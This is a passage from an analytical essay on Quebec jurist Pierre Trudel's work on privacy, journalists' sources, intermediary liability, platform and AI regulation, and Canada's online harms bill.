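The dispute over payments shows a weakness in flexible statutes that Trudel says little about. Because the companies' duties are set out in the CRTC's decisions rather than in the act, a government can try to undo those duties without asking Parliament to change the law.

### Privacy in electronic networks

In 1997 a committee of Quebec's National Assembly was studying a report by the Commission d'accès à l'information, the province's privacy regulator. In *Approches et stratégies pour améliorer la protection de la vie privée*, Trudel and Benyekhlef (1997) advised the committee that the law defined personal information too broadly, as any information that concerns a natural person and allows that person to be identified. They thought this blocked the circulation of information that had nothing to do with privacy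 and weakened the protection of information that did. They proposed two alternative definitions. The first would cover only information about some element of a person's private life. The second would cover information that concerns a person or identifies them, unless it is public in character. The second is wider in one respect than the existing law, which required information to meet both conditions.

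They would still have restricted what people do with public information, because someone who combines many harmless facts can learn a private one. On an open discussion list, for example, members may see each other's email addresses, but anyone who copies those addresses for another purpose probably invades their privacy.

It is hard to decide what belongs to private life. Trudel and Benyekhlef say that it depends on the person's position and the circumstances, so the health of a public figure may be a matter of public interest when an ordinary citizen's is not. A judge can work this out after the event, but a company with a million customer records needs to know in advance whether the law applies to those records. The broad definition, which Quebec has kept, is cruder but easier for the company to use.

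The rest of the brief dealt with enforcement when data can cross a border in seconds. Trudel and Benyekhlef recommended industry codes, standard contracts and online mediation, backed by the statute. They warned that companies writing the codes alone might neglect the people whose data they held, and suggested giving users or a neutral third party a role. They also wanted Quebec to help design technical standards, and mentioned a project that would let a browser compare a website's privacy practices with the user's preferences. Trudel returned to much of this three years later in his general account of internet law.

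### Journalists' sources

Quebec announced its inquiry into the confidentiality of journalists' sources in 2016, after news broke that police had monitored journalists' phones to find out whom they were talking to. The commission asked Trudel questions, and in his paper he advised it not to define a journalist. Almost anyone can now reach an audience, and he compared a person's Twitter followers to a newspaper's subscribers. He also noticed that people who define journalism tend to describe the kind they consider good. He proposed protecting the journalistic act, which consists of gathering information, judging its importance for a particular audience and publishing it. A teenager with a YouTube channel about makeup performs this act as much as a newspaper reporter does, as long as her purpose is lawful.

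The category is very broad, and some people would surely invoke it just to shield a friend. Trudel leaves such cases to a later stage, where a judge weighs the interests at stake. Canadian courts use the Wigmore test, named after the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A court asks whether the source spoke in confidence, whether the relationship depends on confidentiality, and whether the community should foster that relationship. It then asks whether the public interest in protecting the source outweighs the interest in getting at the truth. A teenager who only wanted to protect a friend would probably fail at one of the last two steps.

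Trudel would put similar criteria in a statute, so that people deciding whether to promise confidentiality can see what a judge would consider. He doubted that a legislature could go much further, because even people in the field disagree about which interest should prevail. He thought courts should then ask only whether the journalist's assessment was reasonable, and reject it only if it was badly wrong.

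When the Supreme Court applied the Wigmore test to the *National Post* in 2010, it placed the burden of proof on the newspaper, which had to show that the balance favoured secrecy. Trudel accepts that a statute may contain exceptions, for national security or to save a life, but he wants whoever invokes an exception to prove that it applies and explain why. If the police claimed that a leak had endangered an operation, for example, they would have to show how. He was particularly wary of the national security exception because people disagree so much about what national security requires.

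He also opposed protecting only those who follow a single code of ethics, which he compared to granting freedom of religion only to people who have the "right" religion. Such codes can be stricter than the law, and tying protection to one would indirectly impose its rules. He referred the commission to his 2015 article *La faute journalistique en droit civil* on the damage that ethics can do in liability cases. He also blamed a Supreme Court decision, probably the 2004 *Néron* case, which held Radio-Canada liable for a report partly because the broadcaster's own ombudsman had criticised it.

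Instead of a code, Trudel proposed a general duty to consider the consequences of publishing and to be able to explain the decision afterwards. Judges may still apply professional ethics when they decide whether the explanation is reasonable, as Trudel had described in the 1990s. The duty could also put reporters in a difficult position when explaining why they trusted a source would reveal the source's identity.

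The commission, under the judge Jacques Chamberland, reported in December 2017. It agreed with Trudel that legislation was needed and recommended that Quebec pass a law to protect journalists' sources and material. The federal law that Parliament had passed two months earlier shows how far his advice was from the prevailing view. It requires anyone who wants a journalist to reveal a source to justify the disclosure, which goes further than Trudel's proposal on exceptions. But it protects only people whose main occupation is paid journalism, along with their assistants, so a teenager who makes videos in her spare time would not qualify.

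## Le Devoir columns and positions on platforms and AI

Trudel has also written for readers outside the law. He was still a regular columnist for *Le Devoir* in June 2024, according to the note at the end of his talk *La culture numérique* (Trudel, 2024), and he sat on a commission on academic freedom for the federation of Quebec university professors. He set out his position on platforms and AI at length in talks during these years. It grew out of his work in the 1990s on the narrower question of who should answer for harmful content that someone else has put online.

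### Liability for other people's content

In 1997 Trudel and three practising lawyers, Michel Racicot, Mark Hayes and Alec Szibbo, examined this question for the federal industry department. The main conclusion of their study, *The Cyberspace Is Not a "No Law Land"*, was that the law on defamation, obscenity, hate propaganda and copyright already applied to the internet. It was harder to say which of the companies between an author and a reader were liable for a breach, and liability depended largely on what each company knew and could control.

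Quebec's legislature settled part of the problem in 2001 with a statute on the legal framework for information technology. As Trudel (2019) summarizes the rule in slides on social media, an intermediary (a service that carries other people's content) is not initially liable for that content but may become liable once it knows the content is illegal. Under the statute, intermediaries also have no duty to monitor what they store or transmit. European Union law takes a similar approach.

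Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a roofer in Laval takes deposits and never does the work. On the day she posts it, she is responsible for her words and the site is not, even if its staff could have found the post by looking.

A week later the roofer writes to the site. If he says only that the post is hurting his business, the site's operators will know that he objects to it, but not that it is illegal. If he sends the signed contract and photographs of the finished roof, they will find it much harder to claim they didn't know, and they will have to act promptly, for instance by blocking access to the post.

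If the site refuses, the roofer can sue both the site and the customer. The court must still decide whether the post was defamatory, whether the site knew enough after reading his letter, and whether it then did too little. The site would be liable mainly for harm done after it received the letter, while the customer would be liable for harm from the day the post appeared.

In the United States, the roofer could probably sue only the customer. Trudel notes that American courts read section 230 of the Communications Act as giving online services almost complete immunity for third-party content. A Quebec judgment also would not help the roofer much against a company whose assets are all in the United States, because a 2010 federal statute stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that conflict with section 230. In Trudel's terms, the Quebec rule creates a serious legal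 risk mainly for companies with something to lose in Canada.

The rule will lead cautious companies to remove some lawful criticism, because once a complaint arrives, a site takes a risk by leaving the post up and loses almost nothing by taking it down. Trudel's account of defamation shows how easily this could happen. In *Les limites à l'expression de propos controversés* (Trudel, 2023), he warns that the wider the definition of fault, the narrower the freedom of expression. Judges therefore tolerate some exaggeration. For example, he cites a suit by a Muslim school in Montreal against the writer Djemila Benhabib, who had compared its teaching to indoctrination in a military camp. The Quebec Superior Court dismissed the suit in 2016. A moderator may have to make a similar decision with only the complaint, without the evidence from both sides that a judge hears.

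In March 2023, Quebec's justice ministry commissioned a study on updating the 2001 statute. The resulting report, *LCCJTI+* (Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys, 2023), expresses the views of its three authors and does not bind the ministry. In his 2024 talk, Trudel says that the economy is now very different from the one on which the statute's liability rules were based. Those rules assumed a fairly clear line between professionals and individuals, but the same person may now be a consumer in the morning and a seller or broadcaster in the afternoon.

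A false post about the roofer may do little harm on a page that nobody visits, but a great deal if a social network recommends it to everyone in Laval. Under the 2001 rule, the company's liability depends on what it knew about the post and what it did after finding out. The rule gives much less guidance on a company that helped spread the post before anyone complained. Trudel's list of *Publications 2023* includes a short article from autumn 2022 whose title is a question about who is responsible for the viral circulation of content on the internet.

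### Attention, algorithms and AI

In 2023, Trudel argued that the law should regulate how messages circulate as well as their content. He made the argument in *Protéger l'activité expressive ET la liberté d'attention*, a talk on protecting what he calls freedom of attention.

Trudel starts from a 1995 article by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who predicted an age of "cheap speech". Volokh thought the internet would let far more people reach an audience and would give audiences almost unlimited choice. He also expected newspapers to lose their classified advertisements, and intermediaries to take over much of the media's power to decide what the public sees. He mostly welcomed the change, though he saw that extremist groups might also benefit. Trudel further concludes that when anyone with a phone can publish, speaking costs very little and listeners' attention is the scarce resource.

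This changes how censorship can work. Suppose a town councillor posts a plan for new housing, and an opponent uses automated accounts to bury it under thousands of invented comments. Her post stays up, but hardly anyone will read it. A constitutional right that protects her only against the state does not help. Trudel adds that platforms have little financial reason to remove such material, since anything that holds attention helps sell advertising.

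Freedom of expression has always included a freedom to receive information, and Trudel regards freedom of attention as part of it. He points out that the law has long protected attention in some settings, for example through rules against misleading commercial and political advertising. He also quotes a 1951 decision in which a federal appeals court in Washington sided with passengers who had to listen to radio programmes on public transport. That decision is a poor precedent because the US Supreme Court reversed it the following year. *Irwin Toy*, a Canadian case that Trudel cites for a different purpose in his other 2023 talk, would have been a better one. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld Quebec's ban on advertising aimed at children under 13, who are easy to influence, in that case.

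Trudel proposes a public regulator with the power to find out how a platform's algorithms work and to have experts examine them. Companies that profit from users' data would have to identify how their services might capture or mislead users' attention, and manage those risks. He wants a flexible statute, as with the Online Streaming Act. Because platforms operate worldwide, he also wants regulators in different countries to work as a network.

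Trudel compares regulating platforms to regulating medicines. Since the mid-20th century, governments have not let companies sell a drug until experts have tested whether it is safe and effective. He thinks platforms deserve the same treatment because they are also complex objects that affect people's lives.

The comparison is useful in arguing that the company should have to produce the evidence, but less helpful in deciding what to test. A drug trial measures a defined outcome in a group of patients, but people disagree about whether an angrier public debate is a harm at all, and a recommendation algorithm may change many times during a single drug trial. Speech, unlike drugs, also has constitutional protection. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, considers the limits of product-safety reasoning in a paper for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. She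 finds some design requirements easier to justify, especially those that give users more control, such as tools to mute people or filter content. She also gives the example of a feature that shows other news sources next to a post flagged as misinformation.

It is also hard to say which ways of attracting attention the law should forbid. Trudel relies on the French authors Célia Zolynski, Marylou Le Roy and François Levin, who describe how platforms exploit cognitive biases. Endless scrolling and videos that start automatically keep people watching, and "likes" reward them for taking part. But these authors warn that the line between manipulation and convenient design is vague. Trudel accepts the difficulty, since anyone who wants to persuade must first attract attention. He says the law has to separate lawful methods from unlawful ones, but he does not offer the test a regulator would need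 to do so.

The 2023 proposal mainly targets one use of AI, the algorithms that decide which messages people see. AI also makes false images and videos easy to produce. Trudel reports that researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands recommend regulating or prohibiting the making, distribution and even possession of tools designed to produce deepfakes, and requiring platforms to do more checking before publication. A ban on possession is hard to reconcile with Trudel's later statement in the same talk that the law must distinguish a fake made to deceive from one made as a joke, since the same software may produce both.

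In his 2024 talk, Trudel focuses more on automated decisions. He lists algorithms that replace a human decision without any transparency among the new risks, and says that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, makes the process even more opaque. He also applies his older ideas about technical architecture and legal risk to platforms and connected devices.

Trudel thinks the division of public bodies by subject is out of date. A music service that uses AI to choose songs based on a listener's past behaviour, for example, raises questions of privacy, culture and consumer protection at once, and a separate regulator may be responsible for each. He wants these regulators to act together, but does not say which should prevail if they disagree.

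His most unusual proposal is to treat the combined data on which such systems depend as a collective resource, while keeping privacy protection for any use that identifies an individual. Privacy law mostly gives each person some control over information about herself. Trudel considers this inadequate and scorns the idea that people can protect themselves by changing their settings or leaving Facebook. One reason is that personal data are rarely about only one person. Someone who gives an app access to her contacts or photographs also hands over information about her friends, who have not agreed to this. Another is that a company creates value by combining the data of millions of people.

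Both talks suggest a comparison with broadcasting, which Trudel makes explicit in the April 2023 talk. Nobody has a prior right to a radio frequency, and the state can attach conditions when it lets a broadcaster use one. Trudel asks why anyone should assume that the value drawn from everybody's data is private property. The comparison only partly works, because frequencies must be allocated to prevent interference between stations in the same place, while any number of companies can use the same data. The case for public control of data therefore has to rest on how people produce the data and what companies do with them, and Trudel's example of the contact list supports that case better than the radio spectrum does.

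### The expert group and the online harms bill

In 2022 Trudel and Laidlaw co-chaired an expert group that advised the Department of Canadian Heritage on online safety. A year earlier, the government had proposed requiring platforms to deal with reports of certain illegal content within 24 hours. Critics objected that companies would remove lawful posts to be safe. Companies may do the same under the Quebec rule, but it gives them much more time to decide.

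The group finished its meetings on 10 June 2022. Its members broadly favoured requiring platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, under the supervision of an independent regulator. They disagreed on some points, including whether the law should cover private messages. Canadian Heritage then consulted other people on this advice. The Gouvernement du Canada (2023) reports that participants generally agreed that government should act, and that most wanted strong enforcement.

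On 26 February 2024 the government tabled Bill C-63, whose main part was an Online Harms Act. The Gouvernement du Canada (2024) presented it as a basic standard that would keep children safe and defend freedom of expression. The Bibliothèque du Parlement's summary describes a duty to act responsibly, a digital safety commission to enforce the act and an ombudsperson for users. The bill kept a 24-hour deadline only for material that sexually victimises children and for intimate images shared without consent.

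This was close to what the group had recommended and to Trudel's idea of regulating processes. But he can't be credited personally, because the group had a dozen members and Britain and the European Union had already moved in the same direction. The bill also left out much of what worried him. It covered seven kinds of harmful content, such as incitement to violence and the bullying of children, but not disinformation. It would mostly not have applied to the automated accounts that bury the councillor's housing plan.

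The House of Commons justice committee began a preliminary study of the bill in December 2024, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

### The free-expression objection

In another paper for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Jonathon Penney, a law professor at York University in Toronto, writes that one of the most frequent and forceful criticisms of the federal proposals is that such laws would discourage people from speaking. People who are unsure what the law allows may say less than they are entitled to, and companies that are unsure may remove more than they have to. Penney is sceptical of some who raise the objection, because social media companies have been very good at using it for their own purposes.

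Trudel rejects many limits on freedom of expression. In his April 2023 talk he argues that in Canada only a rule of law may restrict it, meaning a norm that the state recognises and applies. Codes of ethics, lists of good practices and a group's sensibilities cannot do so by themselves. He cites the Supreme Court's 5 to 4 decision in 2021 in favour of the comedian Mike Ward, who had mocked a young singer with a disability. The majority held that a "right not to be offended" has no place in a democratic society. Trudel explains that the court had to decide whether the jokes were discriminatory, not whether they were in good taste.

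A statute that restricts expression must also pass the test that courts apply under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The state has to show that the law meets a real and pressing need, that its methods are rationally connected to that need, that it restricts expression as little as reasonably possible, and that its benefits outweigh its harm. Courts are strictest about political speech. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on publishing new opinion polls in the last days of an election campaign. Courts give the legislature more latitude when it regulates advertising or protects a vulnerable group.

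Trudel is particularly wary of laws against falsehood. He says that whether a statement counts as true depends on the method used to validate it, and that those who judge other people's conduct must accept that several such methods coexist. When it is unclear whether a matter is of public interest, he would favour the freedom to publish. These views help explain why he prefers to regulate processes. A law requiring platforms to switch off automatic playback would apply to every video, whatever its message, and would probably survive the Charter test more easily than a law against false statements about vaccines.

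He answers the critics as he did on the Online Streaming Act, by arguing that private companies already regulate speech online. In his words, they have a power of life and death over expression, and they can close an account whenever it suits them. The Charter protects people against the state but generally does not bind these companies. Some censorship will always exist, he says, so what matters is that it can be tested through open deliberation and review by a judge. Élisabeth Brière, a Liberal MP, raised a related point when the justice committee heard Laidlaw. According to openparliament.ca, she observed that platforms do not always follow their own rules and asked whether the bill could hold them in check.

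This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the choice is between regulation and freedom, but it is less convincing as an answer to the fear of excessive removal. Suppose a platform has a general duty to reduce the risk of hatred, and its software deletes a harsh but lawful post about immigration that no judge has seen. The company will say it was applying its terms of use, and the government will say it never asked for this post to be removed. The writer has lost her audience through a combination of public pressure and private decision that Trudel's principle was supposed to prevent.

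She would need a way to challenge the removal, and somebody would need to check how often the company makes such mistakes. Trudel's demand for public access to the workings of algorithms would help with that check. His principle seems to require that she can eventually challenge the removal before a judge, although with millions of removals a court could hear only a tiny share.
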